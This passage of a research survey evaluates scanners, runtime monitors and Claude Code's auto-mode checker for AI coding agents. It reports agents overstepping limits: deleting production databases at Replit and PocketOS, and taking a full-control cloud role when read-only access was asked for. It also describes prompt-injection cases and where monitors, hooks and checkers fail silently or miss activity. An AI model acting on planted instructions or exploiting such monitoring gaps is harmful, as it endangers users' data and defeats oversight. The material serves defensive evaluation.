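A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, June 2026) compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's static analysis and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Between pairs of scanners, Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.065 to 0.104, and kappa from 0.045 to 0.082. For example, VirusTotal and the static scanner gave the same result for 87% of skills, but chance alone would have produced almost the same figure.

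The Jaccard figures understate the scanners' agreement because SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and VirusTotal only 8%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their Jaccard score would have been only 0.16, compared with the actual 0.094. Kappa accounts for the different flag rates and is still close to zero. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, only a little above its overall rate of 49%.

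Neither measure shows which scanner is right. If one scanner flagged only malicious skills and the other flagged only harmless ones, their overlap would be zero, whichever scanner did which. Two scanners can also agree because they make the same mistake.

### Checking the flags by hand

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They could match the exact files to the scan results for only 276 skills, and sampled 180 of these. Two annotators with software security experience reviewed the sample without seeing the scanners' results, then settled disagreements by discussion. The annotators judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that deserved human review, a broader question than whether it was malicious.

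| Scanner | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |

The annotators judged that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag, so flagging skills at random would have achieved about 39% precision. VirusTotal's precision was only somewhat higher, although it is unfair to judge a malware detector on whether it finds other kinds of problems, such as privacy problems. Of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged, 24% deserved a flag, so a clean result from all three was weak evidence that a skill needed no further checking.

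Agreement between two scanners can also be weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to recheck 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analyser had flagged. When checked against the GitHub projects they came from, only 15 of the skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that runs deployment commands may look alarming on its own but normal as part of a deployment tool.

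That figure probably understates the danger. A skill counted among the 15 only if it matched its project and the project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an innocent-looking project could have been missed. The model also received only short extracts from each project. However, two reviewers who checked a small sample by hand agreed that all 18 available projects were benign. Holzbauer and colleagues describe their score as a way to decide what to review first, not as proof that a skill is safe.

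### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers need a large set of reliably labeled skills to measure scanners' miss rates accurately. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) assembled one from 13 public collections, 11 of which supplied malicious skills.

Wang and colleagues used labels from existing collections rather than judging the skills on their own. They accepted a "malicious" label only if they could obtain the skill's text and the collection gave adequate evidence of malicious intent. About half of the 8,414 records that qualified were attacks that researchers had built. For most of the others, people had judged the skill malicious and a test run had confirmed its behaviour. They never accepted a malicious or harmless label based only on a scanner's verdict, because other scanners would then have scored better by repeating that scanner's mistakes. After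 removing duplicates and 34 skills with conflicting labels, they had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. The benchmark includes 157 skills that an earlier study by Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, out of 98,380 publicly available skills. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 and judged only 95 malicious. They classed the others as benign, risky without malicious intent, or too ambiguous to call. But the 157 are too small a part of the benchmark to account for scanners missing more than 90% of malicious skills.

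Two scanners missed more than 90% of the malicious skills in the benchmark's random split, which set aside 1,948 skills at random for testing. Cisco's scanner in local mode caught 6.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector, with its model switched off, caught 3.3% and flagged 0.2%. SkillFortify, an open-source scanner that relies on predefined patterns, caught 55.3% but flagged 42.1% of the harmless skills, which is not much better than flagging half of all skills at random.

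SkillFortify did even worse on a second test set of three entire collections. It caught 25% of the malicious skills and flagged 50% of the harmless ones, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than the ones it didn't. One of the three collections was SkillFortify's own benchmark. On the other two, it caught 17% of the malicious skills and flagged 60% of the harmless ones.

Local mode leaves out much of what these products can do. Wang and colleagues ran every scanner without a language model or cloud service and gave it only the SKILL.md file, so it couldn't find malware in the skill's scripts or other files. *SkillScreen* (2026), which presents another detector, suggests that some skills may have been labeled malicious because of code outside SKILL.md. The 6.5% is therefore a fair measure of what Cisco's local rules can find in the instructions, but a poor estimate of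 how the full product performs.

Cisco's scanner performed very differently in other tests. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In its default configuration, it caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. Yang and colleagues gave the scanner a stronger model and tested it on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. It caught 95% of the malicious skills and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review, had the best overall score in that test.

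The last column of this table gives the calculated precision for a registry where one skill in 1,000 is malicious. That is close to the rate in Liu and colleagues' study if we count only the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues confirmed as malicious, although the study may have missed others.

| Test | Scanner and setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Precision at one in 1,000 |
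|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, random split | Cisco, local mode | 6.5% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, random split | SkillSpector, no model | 3.3% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, random split | SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% | 0.1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.5% |
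| Yang and colleagues | skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 1.5% |

The detection rate of Cisco's scanner ranges from 6.5% to 95.1%, depending on the files it receives, the model, the threshold and the test skills. The threshold alone explains little of this range, since local mode caught 12.7% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark when Wang and colleagues also counted medium-severity findings. Truong-Le and colleagues used a separate set of skills to choose the cut-off for the number of alerts, which may be why adding a model lowered the scanner's recall even though the model can't remove findings.

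On such a registry, no more than about one in 60 flags from any scanner in the table would be correct. Cisco's 1.6% is uncertain because it rests on two false alarms among 447 harmless skills. Flags are much more likely to be correct during a large attack. An early audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills by Koi Research, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. At that rate, about two-thirds of skill-vetter's flags would be correct.

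### Does combining scanners help?

Koc and colleagues argue that low overlap doesn't mean the scanners are bad, because each one looks for something different. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. They therefore recommend that registries use several scanners in layers. Four of the six authors work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible and can be tested with the paper's data.

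ClawHub combines the scanners' results with information about a skill's origin and history, and a language model then gives the skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. This table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group. The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, show how often the registry would flag skills if it required a flag from at least one scanner or from all three.

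| Flagged by | Malicious (206) | Suspicious (25,504) | Clean (41,743) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 72.8% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| Static analysis | 12.6% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| SkillSpector | 6.8% | 75.3% | 32.7% |
| Any of the three | 75.7% | 79.1% | 36.6% |
| All three | at most 6.8% | at most 1.8% | at most 1.1% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills and few of the suspicious ones, and SkillSpector did the reverse. Requiring all three scanners to agree would therefore catch at most 14 of the 206 malicious skills.

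But flagging a skill whenever any scanner does isn't much better. Compared with VirusTotal alone, this would catch six more malicious skills but also flag 13,426 more clean ones. For suspicious skills, it improves on SkillSpector by only four percentage points. These verdicts also favor the scanners, because the model that made them had already seen the scanners' results.

Xiong and Zhang's human labels don't have that problem and lead to a similar conclusion. Their published rates imply that flagging a skill whenever any of the three scanners did would have caught about 65% of the skills that deserved a flag, compared with 61% for the model-based scanner alone. The false-alarm rate would have risen from 19% to 31%. If the scanners' misses had been independent, together they would have caught about 77%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the scanners tend to miss the same skills and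 that much of their disagreement comes from separate false alarms.

Scanners that detect different things can still be useful together if the registry keeps their results separate. A match with known malware could block a skill, while a SkillSpector warning could show the user what the skill can do. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, and ClawHub rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, since the skill has sensitive access and doesn't hide it, but a single combined flag couldn't show both facts.

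### When researchers test their own scanners

Some of the best published results come from researchers who compared their own scanner with others. In *Scan Before You Install* (October 2026), Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues tested theirs against Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector, AgentSkillsScanner and SkillSieve on 556 skills from a public benchmark. Theirs caught 95.9% of the bad skills and flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones, the best overall score of the five.

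Gandhi and colleagues' scanner benefited from their definition of a bad skill, which included skills with accidental security weaknesses as well as malicious ones. They had designed the scanner to find both. SkillSieve flagged only 0.6% of harmless skills but caught 55% of the bad ones. Many of its misses were accidental weaknesses, which its first filter cleared before any model checked them. On a second benchmark, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner again had the best overall score, with 91% recall and a 1.2% false-alarm rate, although AgentSkillsScanner caught more of the malicious skills and SkillSieve raised fewer false alarms.

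Their test on real skills is more persuasive because three analysts from outside the research team checked the results. The scanner reported 59 problems in 1,587 skills from popular GitHub projects, and the analysts confirmed 53 of them. Some skills could run commands chosen by a stranger, although none of the skills was malicious. The scanner reported problems in fewer than 3% of the skills, far below SkillSpector's 49% on ClawHub, but the analysts checked only 52 skills for missed problems.

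Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that also runs each skill in a sandbox and records what happens. It caught 68 of their 80 malicious skills, the same number as Cisco's scanner with a small model, and flagged five of the 60 harmless ones, compared with 40 for Cisco's. With only 60 harmless skills, the system's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Cisco's scanner doesn't separate the effect of their design from that of the model. A second experiment, which used the same model throughout, supports the design more strongly, because adding evidence from the sandbox raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85.

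Even a good detector can become impractical if it has to catch nearly every malicious skill. The detector in *SkillScreen* caught 95.6% of malicious skills with a false-alarm rate of 2% to 4%. To catch 99%, it had to flag 20% to 25% of harmless skills.

Like the injection classifier Gate, a scanner can look better than it is when it is tested on data that resembles its training data. Wang and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to compare with the commercial and open-source scanners. On the random split, it caught 96.5% of malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of harmless ones. On collections it had not been trained on, it caught almost as many malicious skills but flagged 62% of the harmless ones. It seems to have learned what harmless skills looked like in particular collections and to have flagged unfamiliar styles.

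### Risks that a scan of one package can't show

Most scanners examine one skill at a time, but agents use several together. Gandhi and colleagues found a skill that searches past conversations and another, by a different developer, that posts messages to Slack. Neither is harmful alone. But if a stranger has planted an instruction in an old conversation, the agent may retrieve it with the first skill and then use the second to send out private information. In simulated attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the planted instruction in two of 12 runs and GLM-5 in seven of 12. A scanner has to check a new skill together with the user's existing ones to find such problems.

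A package can also change after the scan. Skills.sh sends users to the original GitHub project instead of keeping its own copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and another marketplace that depended on seven abandoned project addresses, which a stranger could have taken over. A registry can reduce this risk by distributing the exact copy it scanned, as ClawHub does.

That remedy doesn't work for an MCP server that runs on someone else's computer, because its owner can still change the server. The labelled tests here also provide little evidence about MCP servers. Wang and colleagues left 180 MCP configurations out of their benchmark because the configurations weren't skills. Cisco makes a separate scanner for MCP servers, and researchers have tested it on recorded agent sessions.

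## Agent-governance platforms and runtime monitors

A scan before installation can't show what an agent later does with the package. Agent-governance platforms try to cover that too. They list the coding agents a company's developers use, check the agents' settings and enforce rules while the agents work. Some also include a runtime monitor, which follows the agents' processes on the machine.

Buyers have little public evidence of how well agent-governance platforms and runtime monitors work. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zenity and Snyk each sell a product that supports named coding agents. Only CrowdStrike's has a published detection figure, which is given without a false-alarm rate.

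*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services and the University of Georgia, provides better evidence about monitoring in general. The researchers tested ten detectors on 4,047 recorded agent sessions. Most detectors did best when they combined the agent's own records with records from the operating system. The researchers also tried two existing tools in their basic settings, and neither could tell harmful sessions from harmless ones.

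### What the platforms do

A platform starts with an inventory of agents, because security teams often don't know which ones their developers have installed. Microsoft Defender looks for more than 20 agents and the MCP servers connected to them. Fixed lists of agents soon go out of date, so Palo Alto Networks uses a language model to recognise new ones. Its *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) adds that the product flags developers who use a personal account with an agent on a work machine. A personal account may let the provider train on the employer's code, which a business contract would usually forbid.

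The next step is to review each agent's permissions. Zenity, which specialises in securing AI agents, looks for agents that run commands without asking, disabled sandboxes, and unreviewed MCP servers. These are examples of what OWASP calls excessive autonomy and excessive permissions. They are relatively easy to find because the evidence is in a settings file and the platform doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

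Platforms can also enforce a company's own rules. Koi, the Palo Alto Networks product, lets administrators restrict shell commands, file access, network requests and the use of particular tools. A rule can block an action or make the agent ask the user first. Snyk's platform, Evo, blocks any MCP server that isn't on the company's approved list. Such a list is easy to enforce, but a server can change after the company approves it. The postmark-mcp server turned malicious after fifteen clean versions, so it could have stayed on an approved list unless the company approved each version separately.

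Session logs help after something has gone wrong. Koi groups events into a timeline for each session that shows the user, the model, the installed extensions, the commands and any blocked actions. After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the most quoted explanations came from the agents themselves. A log of what the agent read and ran would be much better evidence.

The last of the five functions is to raise an alert when an agent reads suspicious text or behaves suspiciously. It is the hardest to do well, and its error rates matter most.

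### Where the information comes from

Most of these products rely on hooks, which are fixed points in an agent's loop where the harness passes details to an outside program and can wait for a decision. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* uses three hooks, which run when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call and after a tool call. CrowdStrike can block at any of these points. Blocking after the call is too late to stop the command, but it may keep the output, and any instruction planted in it, from influencing the agent's next step.

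A hook shows the command an agent proposed, but not everything the command then does. To detect that later activity, CrowdStrike uses the sensor its customers already run on their machines to detect other threats. Its Falcon Guardian product, launched on 1 September, links prompts and tool calls to the programs they start (CrowdStrike, 2026). If the links are reliable, an analyst who notices a script reading a private key could trace the script to the tool call that started it, and then to the user's request.

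CrowdStrike also inspects network traffic between the machine and AI services, but by default it analyses only what the user typed and the assistant's immediate reply, according to its *Deploy Falcon Endpoint Collector*. It leaves out intermediate steps to limit data volume and cost, yet an indirect injection usually arrives in those steps, as the output of a tool. The same documentation says that network inspection can only report what it finds. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, a newer product page, says it can also enforce rules, so the documentation may be out of date. The Claude Code hooks do cover tool outputs, but they miss the model's replies, its reasoning and the context of any subagents, the helper agents that it starts.

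Defender can also list an agent in its inventory without protecting it. Microsoft includes Cursor, Cline, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the agents Defender can discover, but Defender's runtime protection supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. That protection is in preview, and Microsoft limits it to Windows machines that receive test versions of Defender's updates.

Hooks can fail without anyone noticing. Endor Labs, which sells a similar product, warns that its hooks never load in Anthropic's Claude Cowork because that agent's sandbox ignores the settings that would activate them. Endor Labs calls the failure "silent", so a security team could easily mistake missing data for evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

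Arnica works in the source-control system, where developers store and share code, and says this leaves "no gap in coverage". That may be true of the skills and agent instructions kept in a company's repositories. But a product monitoring only source control would have had no record of the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because the agent sent it directly to the cloud provider.

### Alerts based on behaviour

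Microsoft Defender's runtime protection mainly looks for planted instructions. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a documentation page with hidden text telling it to send a file of passwords to an outside address. Defender detects the instruction in the tool's response and blocks the action. This is a useful point in the agent's loop to run an injection classifier, but the classifier still has its usual weakness. Microsoft says Defender also helps detect dangerous actions, but it describes the checks as scans for prompt injection. Based on that description, Defender would probably have found nothing at Replit or PocketOS, where no one had planted an instruction.

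Zenity also looks for suspicious sequences of actions. One rule applies when an agent opens a sensitive file, such as a password store, and then tries to make a network request that is unusual for the task. Each action might be allowed on its own, but together they could be data theft. Zenity says it can block the request before it is sent.

This rule could catch harm even when no attacker is involved. PocketOS's agent read a token from a file and then used it in a request to Railway, which is roughly the sequence Zenity describes. Whether the rule would have worked depends on details that aren't public. The token was in a file unrelated to the task, so Zenity might not have classed the file as sensitive, and requests to a company's own cloud provider may have looked normal.

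Another of Zenity's rules flags agents that install packages, write to restricted locations or contact outside addresses immediately after reading external content. Cline's triage agent did this when it read a stranger's issue title and installed a package. But coding agents also do this in routine work, such as when they read a project's README and install the software it lists. Zenity's rule looks for anomalies, so it may allow for this, but its value depends heavily on how often it flags normal work.

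Zenity's third rule flags changes to the files that configure an agent or give it standing instructions, unless the developer explicitly started them. An attacker who changes one of these files can influence every later session. Such a change seems a more promising signal than a package installation, because agents have fewer reasons to edit their own settings.

### What the vendors have published

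CrowdStrike advertises 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" in *Secure AI agents at runtime*, and a footnote attributes the figure to internal benchmark tests. CrowdStrike doesn't define "efficacy" or describe the test data. Its *AIDR Overview* lists separate detectors for other problems, such as poisoned tool descriptions and exposed passwords, and the 99% doesn't appear to cover those.

If "efficacy" means recall, the figure is only half of what a buyer needs, because CrowdStrike gives no false-alarm rate.

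| Product | What it observes | What the vendor says it detects | Published error rate | Test set | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender runtime protection (preview) | Prompts, tool calls and tool responses in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI | Prompt injection and dangerous actions | None found | – | – |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Agent hooks, network traffic, and processes and files on the machine | Prompt injection, poisoned tools, exposed secrets and compromised agents | 99% "detection efficacy" for prompt attacks, with no false-alarm rate | Not described | CrowdStrike |
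| Palo Alto Networks Koi | Installed agents and extensions, accounts, commands and file access | Misleading or risky extensions, personal accounts and breaches of company rules | None found | – | – |
| Zenity | Agent settings, tool calls, MCP content and file access | Unsafe settings, suspicious sequences of actions and changes to agent configuration | None found | – | – |
| Snyk Evo | MCP servers, other agent components and activity reported by hooks | Unapproved or malicious MCP servers, poisoned tools and exposed secrets | None found | – | – |

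A missing error rate doesn't show that a product works badly. Much of what these platforms do, such as listing agents or enforcing an approved list, doesn't produce the errors that detection tests measure. Some features are also very new. TechSpective (2026) reported in March that Agent Guard, Snyk's feature for blocking risky tool calls, was still in private preview.

Microsoft recommends that customers first run its protection in audit mode, which records detections without blocking anything, and spend one to two weeks checking the alerts for false alarms.

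### Two records of the same session

The platforms that combine hooks with an operating-system sensor do so on the assumption that each will reveal things the other misses. King and colleagues tested this assumption, but not on any of these products.

The researchers ran each session in a fresh container, an isolated environment for running software, with Claude Code as the agent. They kept an application record, which included the user's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools that any MCP server offered. They also logged system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Sessions averaged about 3,500 logged events.

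The sessions covered 17 threat models, or attack scenarios. King and colleagues wrote malicious changes for 31 real MCP servers, planted instructions in files, web pages and the agent's memory, and included some harmful requests from users. They also recorded harmless sessions in which the agent used files, programs and network connections for ordinary work.

A tampered MCP server might read a password file while doing the job the user asked for, then send the contents to an attacker. The application record may show only a normal tool call and a correct result, but the system calls show a program opening the password file and connecting to an outside address. Another attack may use misleading text to change which source an agent relies on. That text is in the application record, but the attack may cause no unusual file or network activity for a system-call monitor to detect.

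The ten detectors included conventional machine-learning models that counted events, language models that read summaries of each session, and small language models that King and colleagues had trained for the task. The table gives their average AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
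| Stealing data through log files | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting instructions in tool metadata | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved references | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Adding system calls to the application record raised the average score for all 12 kinds of attack in the study. The gain was largest for theft through log files, because the transcript didn't show the agent reading the credentials or writing the log. Manipulated preferences were hard to detect from either record alone. Combining the two worked noticeably better, but that result comes from only 29 malicious sessions.

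The detectors got these scores on the same kinds of attack they had trained on. King and colleagues then held back one family of attacks at a time from training and tested the detectors on it, which is closer to meeting a new attack. In this test, seven of the ten detectors did best with the combined record. XGBoost, one of the conventional models, scored 0.75 with system calls alone and 0.85 with the combined record.

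A trained version of the small language model Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on unfamiliar attacks, at 0.92, using only system calls. With both system calls and application text, its score fell to 0.79, which King and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting to details of the text.

Even the 0.92 may be too high. The model's summaries included the network addresses each session contacted and the names of its temporary files. For safety, the simulated attackers used addresses from ranges reserved for documentation, which real attackers wouldn't use. When King and colleagues hid most of the addresses and file names and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.76. Some of the hidden information, such as which outside addresses an agent had contacted, would be useful in practice, but the size of the fall suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise features of the test setup.

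The labels may also favour detectors that read system calls. King and colleagues labelled a session malicious only if its records showed that the attack had taken effect, and for many attacks the proof was a particular pattern of system calls. These detectors therefore used some of the same evidence that determined the labels. The conventional models received only counts and ratios, without file names or addresses, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

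### Cisco's scanner on tampered servers

King and colleagues also tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,871 of the sessions that used an MCP server. They ran it in its local mode, which compares the server's list of tools with fixed patterns and doesn't use a language model. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so its flags did not help distinguish malicious sessions from the rest.

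The scanner's rules look for wording from known attacks, but many of the test attacks expressed the same idea in other words. A larger problem was that 52 of the 82 malicious server versions changed what the server did without changing its list of tools. For these, the scanner received the same text as it would have from the original server, so better patterns could not have helped. A scanner that examined the server's code might have found some of these changes.

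The 16.3% is a harsh measure of false alarms. In some of the 1,140 sessions, the server was malicious but the attack had no effect, perhaps because the agent never used the altered tool. King and colleagues counted a flag on such a server as an error, although a developer deciding whether to install it would have wanted the warning. The test therefore shows that the scanner was poor at predicting which sessions would end in harm, which isn't quite what it was built to do.

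King and colleagues compared the scanner with four of their own detectors on the same sessions. The last column below gives the calculated precision if one session in 1,000 were malicious.

| Detector | Malicious sessions caught | Other sessions flagged | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner, local mode | 15.9% | 16.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples | 73.2% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
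| TabPFN | 91.7% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| XGBoost | 92.2% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

King and colleagues' detectors had more information than the scanner. They had the record of the session, while the scanner had only a list of tools from before it began. Three of the detectors had also been trained on similar attacks, and the fourth, Qwen3-80B, had been given examples of them. Even with these advantages, the best detector would raise about 26 false alarms for each real attack at the rate assumed in the table. A stricter threshold would help. At a false-alarm rate just under 1%, XGBoost still caught 86% of the malicious sessions, and about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

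Adding the scanner to XGBoost would have caught only eight more of the 731 malicious sessions. But the scanner can warn developers before they install anything, an advantage the table doesn't show.

### Default rules that flagged every session

The other tool was Falco, an open-source monitor that checks system calls against a set of rules. It is a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) project. King and colleagues adapted Falco's default rules to their recordings, leaving out those that needed information they hadn't collected. They treated a session as malicious if it triggered any rule, and every session triggered at least one.

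Falco's default rules are meant for servers. A web server that suddenly starts a shell, reads a file of user accounts or creates a hidden file may well be under attack. Claude Code routinely opens a shell to run commands, reads system files while loading software and writes hidden files to store temporary data. Every session, harmful or harmless, triggered the rule about sensitive files, and about 99% of each kind triggered the rule about starting a shell.

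Counting how many of Falco's default rules a session triggered barely helped distinguish attacks from an agent's normal activity (AUC 0.57). Detectors trained on the same system calls scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on unfamiliar attacks, so the recordings did contain useful evidence, but the default rules weren't designed to find it.

Other monitoring vendors describe the same difficulty. Sysdig says no established detection layer recognises normal behaviour for coding agents. Elastic describes a Mac on which Claude Code ran commands that opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program that would start automatically. An intruder might do both, but so might an agent helping a developer share a test version of a website.

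Tuning could remove many of the false alarms. A company could exempt the system files and temporary folders that its agents normally use, while keeping the alerts for private keys and unusual connections. The exemptions would have to be narrow, because exempting everything that Claude Code starts would also exempt the commands that an attacker gets Claude Code to run.

Removing the noisy rules wouldn't be enough. One of the few useful default rules flagged connections to non-standard network ports, which appeared in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, only about 0.3% of that rule's alerts would be correct. A rule about reserved addresses raised no false alarms, but it worked only because the researchers had given their fake attackers those addresses.

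New rules may need information about the agent as well as the machine. In May, the Falco team introduced Prempti, an experimental project to apply policies to an agent's tool calls (CNCF, 2026). Such a policy could treat a shell command differently depending on which tool call produced it. King and colleagues didn't test Prempti or a tuned version of Falco.

### From recorded sessions to a developer's laptop

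King and colleagues used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for all the main sessions. To test whether the results depended on that model, they recorded another 592 sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2 and different software around it. Three of the four detectors they tried still scored above 0.84 on kinds of attack the detectors had been trained on.

The fourth, TabPFN, fell to 0.66, largely because it had learned to rely on files that Claude Code always creates in a particular temporary folder. The new software often didn't create them. A monitor could fail in the same way when a company adopts another agent, or when an update changes how its current agent stores data.

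Each container held only one session, so it was easy to tell which system calls belonged to that session. But a developer's laptop may run several agents alongside the developer's own programs. King and colleagues left agents inside code editors and desktop applications for future work, so their study doesn't cover common ways of using Cursor and Cline. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian can connect an agent's activity to the processes it starts on such machines, but the company hasn't published a test of how accurately the product does this.

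The recorded sessions were also short and artificial. Half lasted less than nine seconds, whereas a real coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A longer session gives a monitor more evidence of an attack, but also more harmless activity that could trigger a false alarm. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and redirected all outside network traffic to their own equipment, so connections that might fail in real life succeeded.

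All ten detectors judged each session after it had ended, using the complete record. A product that blocks a tool call has to decide from the record up to that call, so it may make more mistakes than the detectors in the study did. A verdict after the session can still help a company replace a stolen password or find other affected machines. It would have come too late to save PocketOS's data, which was gone within nine seconds of the agent's request.

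The malicious sessions also contained only deliberate attacks, so the study can't show how well either record reveals accidents, such as an agent misunderstanding its user or going too far in trying to help.

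## Claude Code's auto mode: design and the developer's measurements

Auto mode is Claude Code's permission checker. Anthropic tuned it mainly to stop accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS, although it also has to stop actions caused by prompt injection.

In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers, and it became the default on most plans in August 2026. Most of the evidence behind that decision comes from Anthropic or companies that worked with it.

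### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, which it attributed to approval fatigue, in which people who approve requests all day stop paying attention to them. Users could avoid the requests by switching approvals off or by running the agent in a sandbox, but a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks its isolation.

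Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. An attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they want a different design, not because they think the plan is dangerous.

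### A probe and a two-stage checker

One of auto mode's two layers is a probe, an injection classifier that scans tool output before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the agent still gets the text it needs. But the agent may follow a planted instruction despite the warning.

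The second layer is the permission checker, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. It starts with a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it with step-by-step reasoning. Most actions pass the filter, so this slower stage runs only occasionally. It also reuses most of the filter's computation, since only the final instruction in the prompt differs. However, the reasoning stage sometimes allows a dangerous action that the filter had flagged.

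In Anthropic's March design, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't use it to lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something earlier. But the checker also doesn't receive any honest explanation that would have shown an odd command was harmless.

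Removing tool results keeps planted instructions away from the checker. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to an outside address. The checker never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it. But without tool results, the checker also can't trace where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never typed, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

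In Anthropic's tests of other designs, adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since given the checker more context. According to its current documentation, the checker also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This lets a team state a rule once for both the agent and the checker, but the file is often part of the repository, so the checker now reads some repository text. Claude Code also looks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the checker. The result comes from the harness, so the agent can't slant it.

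### How the checker decides what a user authorised

The checker compares an action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user said. The block rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs and searching for usable credentials. By default, the checker treats only the project's folder and the remote repositories already connected to it as trusted.

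A user can authorise many risky actions by naming them. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can't waive the strictest rules, including the one against leaking data, without leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

Auto mode can catch an agent that takes more access than its task needs. When a user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

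A user can also forbid something in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was such an instruction. The checker doesn't store these limits separately. It rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations of a forbidden action.

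When the main agent delegates work to a helper agent, the task it assigns takes the place of a user's message, so anything in the task looks authorised. Auto mode's checker therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over. The checker also reviews the helper's actions at the end, in case something the helper read hijacked it. If this second review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the helper's report, but with a warning attached.

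### Actions that skip the checker

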